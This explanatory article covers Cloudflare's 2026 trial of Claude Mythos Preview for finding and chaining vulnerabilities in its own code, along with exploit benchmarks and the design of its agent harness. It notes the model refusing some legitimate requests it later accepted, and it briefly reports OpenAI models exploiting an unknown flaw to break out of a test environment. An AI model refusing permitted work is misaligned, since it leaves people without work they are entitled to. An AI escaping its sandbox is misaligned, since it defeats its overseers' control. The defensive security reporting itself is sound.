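# Cloudflare's test of Claude Mythos Preview on its own code

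## Cloudflare, Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 18 May 2026 Cloudflare, an American company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, reported on its use of an AI model to look for security flaws in its own software. The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic had built, announced six weeks earlier and given only to selected organisations. Cloudflare ran it on more than fifty of its repositories, each of which stores the source code and history of one program or component. Cloudflare's post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model could join several minor flaws into one serious attack, and could write and run code to show that a suspected flaw was real. The model also refused some legitimate requests, then accepted the same requests in other circumstances. Much of the post describes the system Cloudflare needed to turn the model's output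 into something its engineers could use.

Much of the attention to Cloudflare's test came from the reputation of a model that few people had used. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* how Fortune revealed the model's existence in March, after Anthropic accidentally made public a draft blog post that called it far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. Shares in seven security companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, then fell by between 5% and 11%, as investors worried that such models would reduce demand for ordinary security products. Few outside users had published accounts of the model by May, when Cloudflare, a large infrastructure company, described testing the model on its own code, which it knew well. Cloudflare compared the model's reasoning to the work of a senior researcher, and the video-games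 magazine PC Gamer reported the comparison in *Web infrastructure company Cloudflare says Claude Mythos reasoning 'looks like the work*.

### Why flaws in Cloudflare's code matter to others

Cloudflare's machines sit between websites and their visitors. When someone requests a page on a customer's site, the request goes first to Cloudflare, which can answer it, pass it on to the customer's own server or block it. Its web application firewall (WAF), for example, blocks requests that look like attacks. Customers can also run their programs on Cloudflare's network.

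Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026) says the company sees roughly a fifth of the web, but doesn't specify whether that means sites or traffic. The May post says the company's network serves millions of applications. These are Cloudflare's own figures, but nobody disputes that its share is large.

A fault in Cloudflare's code can therefore disrupt services that other people run, as happened on 18 November 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Matthew Prince* page, which collects the chief executive's posts, a bug in the code that generated a file for its bot-detection product triggered an outage across many Cloudflare services. No attacker was involved. An attacker who exploited a bug in similarly placed code might be able to read or alter customers' traffic, even if the customers' own software had no flaws.

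### The model and the programme

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with a programme for using it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as general-purpose and attributes its skill at security work to a broader ability to write code and carry out tasks with many steps. The paper claims that AI models can now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

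As evidence, it said that Mythos Preview had, in a few weeks, found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had hit five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

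Those abilities were also Anthropic's reason for limiting the model's release. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on an upcoming model in its less powerful Opus line. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company had earlier tested Mythos Preview internally and with an even smaller group, and chose the restricted launch after hearing their feedback.

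Project Glasswing is that restricted launch. Anthropic gives selected organisations the model for defensive work because it expects models of similar strength to spread soon and wants defenders to find and fix what flaws they can before then. It named twelve launch partners, including itself. The others were Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse). Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could scan their own code and open-source code.

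Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, hosts the model for approved customers and said in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that open-source maintainers and companies critical to the internet would get access first.

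Cloudflare fits that description, but it is not one of the twelve. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, counts approximately 50 partners and gives Cloudflare as an example. By elimination, Cloudflare belongs to the larger group of 40 or more, although neither company said so explicitly. It may have joined after the first day, since it wrote on 18 May that the invitation had come "a few weeks ago", but it was still reporting on weeks of use. Anthropic has since released later Mythos models and expanded the programme, adding roughly 150 organisations in the round that CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* covered.

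### The basic vocabulary

An invented example can illustrate nearly all the terms that Cloudflare and Anthropic use. A website has a form that asks visitors for their name. The program behind the form sets aside memory for 50 characters, then copies in the visitor's entry without checking its length. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, where the program stores whether the visitor is an administrator.

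The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could use to make the software do something it should prevent. An *exploit* is the code or input that uses the flaw, in this case a name written so that the overflow turns an ordinary visitor into an administrator. A *proof of concept* can simply show that someone can trigger the flaw. For example, a ten-line test might submit a 51-character name and show that the neighbouring memory has changed.

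Suppose a reviewer reports the missing check, but an earlier part of the program already cuts every name to 50 characters. The report is a *false positive*, because the vulnerability it describes does not exist, and somebody has to spend time finding that out. *Triage* is the work of deciding which reports are real, which of the real ones an attacker could exploit, and which to fix first.

If the form belongs to software that other people also install, the flaw may well receive a *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. CVE is a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to a flaw by the same name. For instance, Mythos Preview found CVE-2026-5194 in wolfSSL, an encryption library that, according to Anthropic, billions of devices use.

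Whether the overflow can happen depends on the programming language. C and C++ give the programmer direct control of memory, so a program written in them will carry out the bad copy. Ordinary code in a *memory-safe language* such as Rust cannot overflow this way, because either the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) rejects the code or the program stops before any damage. Cloudflare uses both kinds of language. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) lists Rust, Go, C, Lua, TypeScript and Python among the languages in its codebase.

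An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools. An agent examining the form might open the source files, find the suspicious copy, write the 51-character test, compile it and run it. The *harness* is the software around the model. It assigns one agent to look for length errors in the form, stores that agent's findings, and passes them to a second agent for checking.

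### What Cloudflare scanned, and under what conditions

Cloudflare started using AI models to look for vulnerabilities in 2025, and in the months before the May post it tried a range of them on its own systems. It therefore ran Mythos Preview in existing harnesses, then used the model to rework them. The reported results come from the model and harness together, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Cloudflare also ran other models through the same harness but did not attempt a benchmark because, it said, Mythos Preview did a different kind of work from its predecessors and a clean comparison would be difficult.

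The code came from five areas, which Cloudflare named but did not explain, so the descriptions here follow the terms' usual meanings. The runtime executes programs, including those that Cloudflare's customers upload. The edge data path handles requests as they pass through Cloudflare's machines around the world, and the protocol stack implements the rules by which computers exchange data. All three handle material from strangers, some of it hostile. The control plane configures and directs the other systems, so anyone who controls it can change what they do. The fifth area was the open-source projects Cloudflare depends on, and a flaw in one of these also concerns every other organisation that uses it.

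Cloudflare called all this "live code", presumably meaning the source code of programs in service. The agents read the source, and they compiled and ran their tests in a scratch directory that the harness set aside for each task. Nothing in Cloudflare's account suggests that they attacked the running network. The company said it did the research in a controlled environment and against its own code, but it did not describe the environment further. Anthropic had supplied the model without the added safeguards of its generally available models.

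Cloudflare said it had used its formal vulnerability management process to triage and validate every vulnerability the model found, and had fixed them "where action was needed". The company may therefore have left some real flaws unfixed because it judged them harmless enough. It did not say how many there were.

Because Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview on its own code, it had the right to examine that code and employed people who could tell whether a finding was true. An outsider would lack both advantages, as do readers of Cloudflare's post. Cloudflare did not name the repositories, give their size, or say how long the scans took.

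### The public record

Five publications carry most of what anyone outside the two companies can know about the test and what grew out of it.

- **18 May 2026.** Cloudflare publishes its account of Mythos Preview and of the harness, with no count of the vulnerabilities.
- **22 May.** Anthropic publishes its first update on Project Glasswing, which includes a figure of 2,000 bugs at Cloudflare.
- **9 June.** Cloudflare explains how it arranges its defences so that a single flaw does limited damage. Nearly all the products in that arrangement are its own.
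- **18 June.** Cloudflare describes the harness in technical detail. By now the system covers 128 repositories and treats models as interchangeable parts, so the figures in this post do not measure Mythos Preview alone.
- **3 September.** Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues, in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense*, announce an invitation-only service that scans customers' code. It builds on Cloudflare's internal harness but runs on models from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, as SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare taps OpenAI’s cyber models to find and block code flaws* (2026) also reported that day.

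Cloudflare and Anthropic wrote nearly all of this material themselves, and both have a commercial interest in it. Anthropic charges for the model, and Cloudflare wrote in May that its products apply the defence principles it was recommending. Press coverage added little independent information. *Anthropic model can chain bugs into exploits, Cloudflare* (Tarre, 2026) summarised Cloudflare's post on the day it appeared, attributed its claims to the company throughout and quoted no outside expert. The Decoder's *Cloudflare says Anthropic's Mythos Preview finds exploit chains* also relies on what Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's chief security officer, wrote.

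Some of the silence is reasonable. By convention, people who find a vulnerability wait 90 days before publishing it, or around 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to update. Anthropic cited this convention in May when it explained why it could not yet give its partners' findings in full. This is a good reason to withhold details about open-source components, which thousands of other organisations must update for themselves. It is a weaker reason for code that runs only on Cloudflare's machines, which the company can fix without waiting for anyone.

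## Chaining bugs and proving they can be exploited

Cloudflare singled out two abilities of Mythos Preview: joining small flaws into one attack ("exploit chain construction") and testing whether a suspected flaw was real ("proof generation").

### How minor flaws become a serious one

One bug may give an attacker what they need to exploit another. Security teams often rate a bug by what an attacker could do with it alone, which can lead them to underestimate it. Suppose an office leaves its staff list in the lobby, and the guard at its side door admits anyone who gives an employee's name. A stranger could get in by using a name from the list, even though neither lapse looks serious by itself.

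Cloudflare's example starts from a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The attacker turns the bug into an ability to read and change memory at will, uses that ability to redirect the program, and then takes full control of the system. Researchers call the intermediate abilities *primitives*. The example is generic, and Cloudflare didn't describe a specific chain from its own code. It also starts from a single bug, so it doesn't illustrate the claim that matters most to defenders, which is that Mythos Preview could combine several low-severity bugs into a severe exploit.

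Cloudflare wrote that such low-severity bugs would traditionally sit unseen in a backlog. Leaving them there is reasonable as long as nobody has time to work out how they combine. A backlog of 200 minor bugs contains 19,900 possible pairs and over 1.3 million possible groups of three. Most of these combinations are useless to an attacker, but a model that can reason about them makes it practical to search for the few that are useful. A low rating is then a weaker reason to leave a bug unfixed. But fixing any one bug in a chain breaks it, so the defender can pick whichever is easiest to fix. Palo Alto Networks, another Glasswing partner, also reported that the model chained minor bugs into severe exploits. This helped both companies decide which low-severity bugs to fix, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research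 group that tracks AI progress.

### The proof loop

To test a suspected bug, Mythos Preview writes code that should trigger it, compiles the code in a scratch environment and runs it. If the program behaves as the model predicted, that proves the bug exists. Otherwise, the model examines the failure, revises its hypothesis and tries again.

In the web form example from the previous section, the program may cut long names to 50 characters before it copies them. If so, nothing happens when the model runs its 51-character test. The output shows that the name had already been cut, so the original guess was wrong and the model must revise or drop it. A model that only reads the code might have reported the bug anyway and left an engineer to discover the earlier check.

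Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a post from Anthropic, point out that a proof of concept shows that someone can reproduce or reach a bug, which is less than showing that an attacker could do harm with it. Cloudflare's account somewhat blurs this distinction by presenting code that triggers a bug as proof that the bug is exploitable. A crash in a scratch directory does not show whether an outsider could cause the same crash in the running service, which Cloudflare's harness examined separately. If the model fails to trigger a bug, that proves little, because the bug may still be real.

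### Cloudflare's comparison with other models

The other frontier models that Cloudflare ran through the same harness found "a fair number" of the same underlying bugs, and in some cases their reasoning went further than Cloudflare had expected. But a model would identify an interesting bug, describe well why it mattered, and then stop without completing the chain or establishing whether the bug could be exploited.

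Cloudflare declined to run a benchmark, so this judgement has no score to support it. The company did not name the other models, say what share of the bugs those models found, or count the chains that Mythos Preview completed.

The comparison may also have favoured Mythos Preview for two reasons. Cloudflare had used the model to rework its harnesses to suit that model's strengths, and it did not say whether it ran the other models before or after the change. Cloudflare's copy of Mythos Preview also lacked the added safeguards that public models have, so a public model might have stopped before the exploit because a safeguard intervened. Cloudflare did not report this as the cause, but its account doesn't exclude it.

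### Tests that start from a known bug

Two academic benchmarks from May 2026 give a model a bug and test whether it can build the exploit, which is the step where Cloudflare saw other models stop.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. Each model received the vulnerable code, a short description and the patch that fixed the bug, and V8's normal defences stayed on. An automatic grader checked 16 milestones, from running the faulty line to running code of the attacker's choice. Every model had the same tools and 300 turns (one turn is a round of thinking plus one tool call).

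Mythos Preview reached the final milestone on 18 of the 41 bugs. None of the eight public models did under the same conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came closest, taking control of the program's execution on one bug, and it completed that exploit when the researchers ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool. Later counts differ slightly. Cheng and colleagues count 21 bugs for Mythos Preview after adding runs in which the harness prompted models to use their remaining turns or to wrap up. Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley also works, credits GPT-5.5 with two.

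The public models routinely reached the faulty code and could often crash the program, but they stopped short of a usable attack. This is close to what Cloudflare described. The result depends partly on Anthropic, which ran the trials of its own models and sent the transcripts to the benchmark's developers for verification.

The lead was much smaller on the other benchmark. For *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) assembled 898 tasks from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each task came with an input that triggered the bug, and the model had two hours to turn it into an exploit that ran code without permission. In the main experiments, the researchers switched off standard defences in the target software. They also switched off the models' own safeguards, so safeguard refusals cannot explain the differences.

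Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120, the older GPT-5.4 on 54 and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model from Anthropic, on 15. The success rates look low partly because many of the bugs cannot lead to such an exploit. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of them can, in which case Mythos Preview would have solved about 27% of the feasible tasks and GPT-5.5 about 21%. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux tasks, succeeding on 22 to Mythos Preview's 12.

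The time limit may have hurt Mythos Preview. It used an average of 102 of the 120 minutes, against 70 for GPT-5.5, though the models also ran in different harnesses. Lee and Brumley limited the number of turns instead of the time, because a time limit puts models with slow providers at a disadvantage. The gap may also be narrower because ExploitGym's main test ran with the defences off. On ExploitBench, most public models failed to get past V8's defences.

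Anthropic had published a more lopsided result from its own test. Opus 4.6 had found a set of bugs in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The security blog flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objects that the target was the engine in a test shell, without the browser's sandbox (the barrier that confines a hijacked page), and that Mythos Preview had not found the bugs. Both points are correct and limit what the result can show about attacks on a real browser, but they don't explain why Mythos Preview succeeded so much more often than Opus 4.6.

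Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but these results and the two academic benchmarks are together fairly strong evidence that Mythos Preview was the best of the models tested that spring at building exploits.

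### Attacks on websites and networks

XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing of websites, set a task closer to ordinary hacking. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a benchmark built from versions of open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities. The model has up to 80 actions, such as running a script, to find the flaw in a running copy of the application and demonstrate a way to exploit it.

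Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could also read the source code. Its advantage over GPT-5.5 was smaller. Once XBOW adjusted for running cost, Mythos Preview was no longer the best choice, and giving a cheaper model more time often worked better.

Ziegler rated the model extremely powerful at auditing source code and good, but less powerful, at validating exploits. Cloudflare praised the model's proofs, and the two assessments probably differ because Cloudflare's agents had the source code and could compile and run pieces of it, while XBOW attacks live sites, where many flaws come from configuration or from how safe components fit together. Even on XBOW's benchmark, where every flaw was visible in the code, removing access to the live site hurt performance more than removing access to the source.

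The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a different kind of chain, in which an attack takes many steps across several machines. Its paper *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The main test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to complete the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a network with industrial equipment.

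AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10, the same as the early Mythos Preview. Informed people disagreed about the two models in April and May partly because some were comparing GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint, while Glasswing partners such as Cloudflare had the stronger one.

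On short, isolated tasks, the early version did about as well as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, completing more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level challenges, according to UC Today. It did better than they did when it had to carry out a plan over many steps, which is also where Cloudflare saw other models stop before finishing. Results from the ranges are weak evidence of how it would perform against well-run companies, because the ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

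### Was it also better at finding bugs?

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, produced the most quoted evidence that it was. After scanning with Opus 4.6, Mozilla fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150, about twelve times as many. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) adds that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity and had averaged 21.5 total security fixes a month in 2025.

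The model may deserve most of the credit for the jump from 22 to 271, but the two counts don't come from a controlled experiment, so its share can't be worked out from them. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the Opus 4.6 project scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and nobody has shown that the later project covered the same code with the same effort. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* reports that Mozilla's engineers credited their harness with a large part of the result, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits "other AI models" for the wider effort. Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found.

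In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), security writer Bruce Schneier called 271 "an extraordinary number". By June he was much less impressed with the model. He wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the common wisdom that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities "is just not true". The post offers no evidence for this claim, and one reader replied that nobody could make it while Anthropic withheld its data.

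*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that Schneier had earlier relied on an experiment by AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability scanning and which he advises. Fort describes the experiment in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. AISLE took bugs that Anthropic had showcased and gave the relevant code to eight small, cheap models. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, and another came close.

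These models had much less to do than Mythos Preview. AISLE had already isolated the faulty function and explained its role, and in its question about the OpenBSD code it pointed to the calculation that goes wrong. In a follow-up, AISLE showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each. Only one model correctly called it safe every time, and three reported a vulnerability every time. A model that always answers "vulnerable" would have passed the original FreeBSD test. Fort acknowledged these limits and did not claim that the small models could find and exploit the bugs unaided.

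Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a harder version of the test. Semgrep, which also sells code scanning, gave five public models the whole file containing each bug and ran each model eight times. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs, and GPT-5.4 reported the FreeBSD flaw as its main finding in only two. When given only the faulty function, both models identified the right FreeBSD function and part of the mechanism every time. Narrowing the search clearly explains much of AISLE's result. But Semgrep did not run Mythos Preview under the same conditions, so its experiment cannot measure that model's lead. And AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that a simple scanner using small models later found the FreeBSD bug without being told where to look, though the LessWrong essay notes that AISLE made no such claim for the OpenBSD bug.

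The best evidence for Schneier's view comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI scanners when Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier tools had already found the other vulnerabilities Mythos Preview could have found. In the comments on the LessWrong essay, Fort wrote that AISLE later scanned the corrected code and found six more vulnerabilities, all of which received CVE numbers. If so, Mythos Preview missed bugs that another system could find, though curl is only one program, it is unusually well audited, and the effort behind the two scans may have differed.

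Much of the dispute mixes up finding and exploiting. The tests described above ask for different things:

| Test | Must the model find the flaw? | Must it build an exploit? |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | No, it receives the patch | Yes |
| ExploitGym | No, it receives a triggering input | Yes |
| Anthropic's Firefox 147 test | No, Opus 4.6 had found the bugs | Yes |
| XBOW's web benchmark | Yes | Yes |
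| AISI's ranges | Yes, in a simulated network | Yes |
| Mozilla's and curl's scans | Yes | No |
| AISLE's first test | Partly, it receives the faulty function | No |
| Semgrep's test | Partly, it receives the file or function | No |

Mythos Preview's large, well-measured leads come mostly from tests that gave the model the bug. These results support Cloudflare's claim about finishing exploits but don't bear on Schneier's claim about finding bugs. AISLE's experiment doesn't address claims about exploitation, because its small models discussed possible exploits without building any. Anthropic added to the confusion by announcing both abilities together in April, though it conceded in its May update that many public models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities.

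Cloudflare observed that other models found a fair number of the same bugs, which implies that they missed some. This puts its observation between the two camps. XBOW's results also suggest that Mythos Preview is better at reading code, at least compared with Opus 4.6. Schneier's flat denial therefore goes further than the evidence. Mythos Preview was probably somewhat better at finding bugs than the public models of the time, but no public test has measured how much better it was for the same money and effort.

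### Later models

Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was a modest advance over Mythos Preview. On a benchmark of complete simulated attacks, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, against 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests and substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox 147 test.

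Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's own assessment found it better at discovering vulnerabilities, the ability for which the evidence for Mythos Preview had been weakest. Unlike Mythos Preview, it has a generally available counterpart, Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

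Rival models have also exploited bugs that no one gave them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts.

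## How the search for bugs was organised

When Cloudflare began using AI to look for vulnerabilities in 2025, it pointed a general coding agent at a repository and told it to find some. The agent produced findings, but Cloudflare judged that it covered too little of the code and that too few of its findings were useful. The company attributed this to context and throughput.

### Why one coding agent was not enough

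A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Everything an agent reads or writes in a session goes into that window, including source files, test output and its own notes. When the window is nearly full, the software around the model replaces the older material with a summary. This is called *compaction*, and the summary can leave out a bug that the agent noticed early on. In June, Cloudflare wrote that this problem starts about an hour into a session.

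Coding agents are also built for a different kind of work than finding vulnerabilities. To add a feature, an agent reads a lot of related code and pursues one idea until it works. Someone looking for vulnerabilities thoroughly examines one small thing, such as a single feature or kind of mistake, then moves on to the next, and does this several thousand times in a large codebase.

Cloudflare estimated that one session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covers "maybe a tenth of a percent" of it, or about 100 lines. At that rate, covering the whole repository would take at least a thousand sessions, and more if any of them examined the same code. Cloudflare did not say how it arrived at the estimate, which depends heavily on what counts as "usefully" covered, since an agent may read thousands of lines without examining them closely. Even if the true figure is ten times higher, a session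 leaves 99% of the code without useful coverage.

A single agent has limited throughput because it follows one line of investigation at a time. A large codebase offers many, and a promising one should branch into several more. Cloudflare still thinks a plain coding agent is fine for a researcher who already has a lead and wants a second opinion. It called subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts for parts of its task, a good starting point. But Cloudflare needed to run hundreds of investigations and keep the results after the session ended so that it could compare them later, and subagents alone don't provide that.

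Anthropic's own set-up for Mythos Preview was simple, but it also split the job into steps. As Fort summarises it, the system ranked files by how exposed they were to attack, prompted the model to scan them, let it test its guesses and then checked the results.

### Narrow tasks and separate questions

Cloudflare's main lesson was to make each task small. A model told only to find vulnerabilities in a repository searches without focus. It does better when it is given one kind of flaw to look for in one function, along with where untrusted input enters, a description of the program, and a record of what earlier agents have checked.

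Cloudflare also found that the model reasons better about whether code is faulty and whether an outsider can reach the fault when it gets these as two separate questions. An agent that has to answer both at once could let a guess about one settle the other. For example, it might assume that some earlier code shortens long names, and so never report a missing length check. And many agents with small tasks covered more than one agent told to be exhaustive, even though someone then has to merge their duplicate reports. (A further lesson, about having a second agent dispute each finding, belongs with the filtering in the next section.)

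Cloudflare published no measurements for any of this. The nearest thing to a test of the first lesson is *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), which scanned a company's production code with a range of models. It compared a bare request to look for vulnerabilities with a longer prompt that listed categories of flaw and explained what to ignore. The longer prompt raised the number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run from 30.5 to 71.5 for the mid-range model GLM-5.1, but only from 80 to 86.5 for the stronger GPT-5.5. Even the bare prompt sent the model to particular files, so the experiment doesn't measure what Cloudflare gained by no longer pointing the model at whole repositories.

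Other developers have divided the work differently. In *DREA* (2026), a research system for finding vulnerabilities in whole repositories, a strong model forms hypotheses and directs the investigation while a small local model does most of the reading. This is largely to reduce cost, because reading uses so many tokens.

### One bug's path through the search

An invented example shows how Cloudflare's stages fit together. A company has a shared library that formats people's names. One of its functions copies a name into a space meant for 50 characters without checking its length, the same mistake as in the earlier web form example. Three programs, each in its own repository, use the library. The first is a public sign-up page. The second sends a newsletter and cuts every name to 50 characters before passing it to the library. The third prints staff badges, using names that the personnel department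 types in.

**Recon** starts with only the library's repository. An agent reads it from the top down and assigns subagents to its parts, perhaps one for names and one for dates. It then writes a document describing how to build the library, where data comes in and which data the code trusts. It also writes the first list of tasks, including one to look for length errors in the handling of names. Without this stage, every later agent would have to work out the library's structure for itself. According to Cloudflare, Recon starts from about ten standard classes of attack and can add new ones that suit the repository. For this library, it might add mistakes with names in unusual alphabets.

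During **Hunt**, agents called hunters treat each task as an attempt to break something. About fifty hunters typically run at once, and each can start a handful of subagents to explore the code. In the example, one hunter reads the copying function, compiles it in a scratch directory and passes it a name of 51 characters. This changes the neighbouring memory, and the hunter files a finding with the test. Cloudflare said that letting hunters build and crash programs improved quality more than any other change.

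Small tasks also protect the hunters from the context problem, and Cloudflare keeps each agent below a quarter of its context window. If the hunter working on names finds something odd in the code for dates, it starts a sibling agent with a precise description of what it found and returns to the names. About 9% of all tasks began this way.

**Gapfill** creates tasks for what the hunters skipped. If the hunter assigned to dates reports that it checked only the English month names, Gapfill queues a new task for the other languages. By June, the harness also kept a grid of the areas of a repository against the classes of attack, and Gapfill created tasks for the squares with little coverage. This counteracts the model's tendency, which Cloudflare observed, to drift towards the kinds of attack that have already worked. After finding one length error, for example, it would keep looking for more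 length errors. The grid presumably depends on Recon's map, so if Recon overlooks part of a program, Gapfill can't use the grid to find that gap.

Before the next stage, another agent tries to disprove the finding, and the harness merges duplicates.

**Trace** takes a confirmed flaw in a shared library and starts one agent for each program that uses the library. The agents use an index of which code calls which, across all the repositories, to find where to look. In the example, the library's code is the same for all three programs, but the names reach it differently. The newsletter agent finds that names arrive already shortened, and the badge agent finds that only staff can enter them. The sign-up agent finds that the page passes on whatever a visitor types, so anyone on the internet can trigger the flaw.

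Cloudflare calls this the stage that matters most, because it separates a flaw from a vulnerability that an outsider can reach. Without it, the company's engineers would know that the library had a bug but not how urgently to fix it. It can also reveal that a seemingly minor bug is exposed in a program the library's maintainers never think about. If the index omits a program, or an agent wrongly concludes that nobody can reach the flaw, an urgent bug looks harmless. Cloudflare has not said how often that happens.

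Trace is the most important stage, and it is valuable to Cloudflare because so much of its code is shared. But Cloudflare advises newcomers to put off tracing across repositories until they have more than one repository that matters. Its recommended minimum is Recon, Hunt and a separate validating agent, with a database to hold the results.

Cloudflare described **Feedback** differently in its two posts. In May, it said the stage turned the reachable flaws from Trace into new hunting tasks. In the example, hunters would next examine what else the sign-up page does with visitors' names. In June, Cloudflare gave that job to Trace and described Feedback as the stage that learns from failures. If validation keeps rejecting reports about code that runs only in the library's tests, Feedback rewrites the waiting tasks so that the next hunters don't repeat the error. Cloudflare did not mention the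 change, so it isn't clear whether it rebuilt the stage or only changed the description.

When a hunter finds nothing, the harness marks the result as shallow and runs the task again. This catches hunters that stopped early or ran into a broken tool, but it also means examining code twice when it has no bugs.

The stages from Gapfill onwards run in a continuous loop. A flaw found late in a run still goes through all of them, and the tasks it generates join the same queue.

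### From a 450-line skill to 128 repositories

In June, Cloudflare disclosed that the harness began as a *skill*, a set of written instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular job. The skill was much smaller than the harness, at about 450 lines, and took an agent through a security audit of one repository in seven phases. Several of the harness's stages, including Recon and Hunt, come almost directly from the skill, and Cloudflare said the prompts still contain its attack scenarios and bug classes nearly unchanged.

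In June the company published a lightly edited version of the skill, so outsiders can examine this part of the system. At the time, it said only that it hoped to release the harness too.

The skill's great weakness was that each run missed many vulnerabilities. According to Cloudflare's *security-audit-skill*, the notes that accompany the public version, a single run found roughly half of the vulnerabilities that repeated runs found in total, and these tended to be the simpler ones. The figure is hard to interpret because the total grows with every run and Cloudflare did not say how many runs it compared.

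Other researchers have measured the same effect and stated the number of runs. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans with the small model GPT-5-mini each reported between 125 and 147 findings. Three scans recovered 75.8% of the ten scans' combined findings, and five recovered 85.7%. These figures imply roughly 55% for a single scan, close to Cloudflare's half. Each further scan added less, with an average of 32 new findings from the second and 18 from the third. Results varied more between runs of *Mjolnir* (2026), a system that searches firmware and chip designs. Five runs reported 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one run.

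Galea Curmi and Wilde found that an average run recovered between 68% and 91% of what a model found in two runs. This seems more consistent, but with only two runs the average can't fall below 50% even if the runs have nothing in common, so 68% is a fairly poor result.

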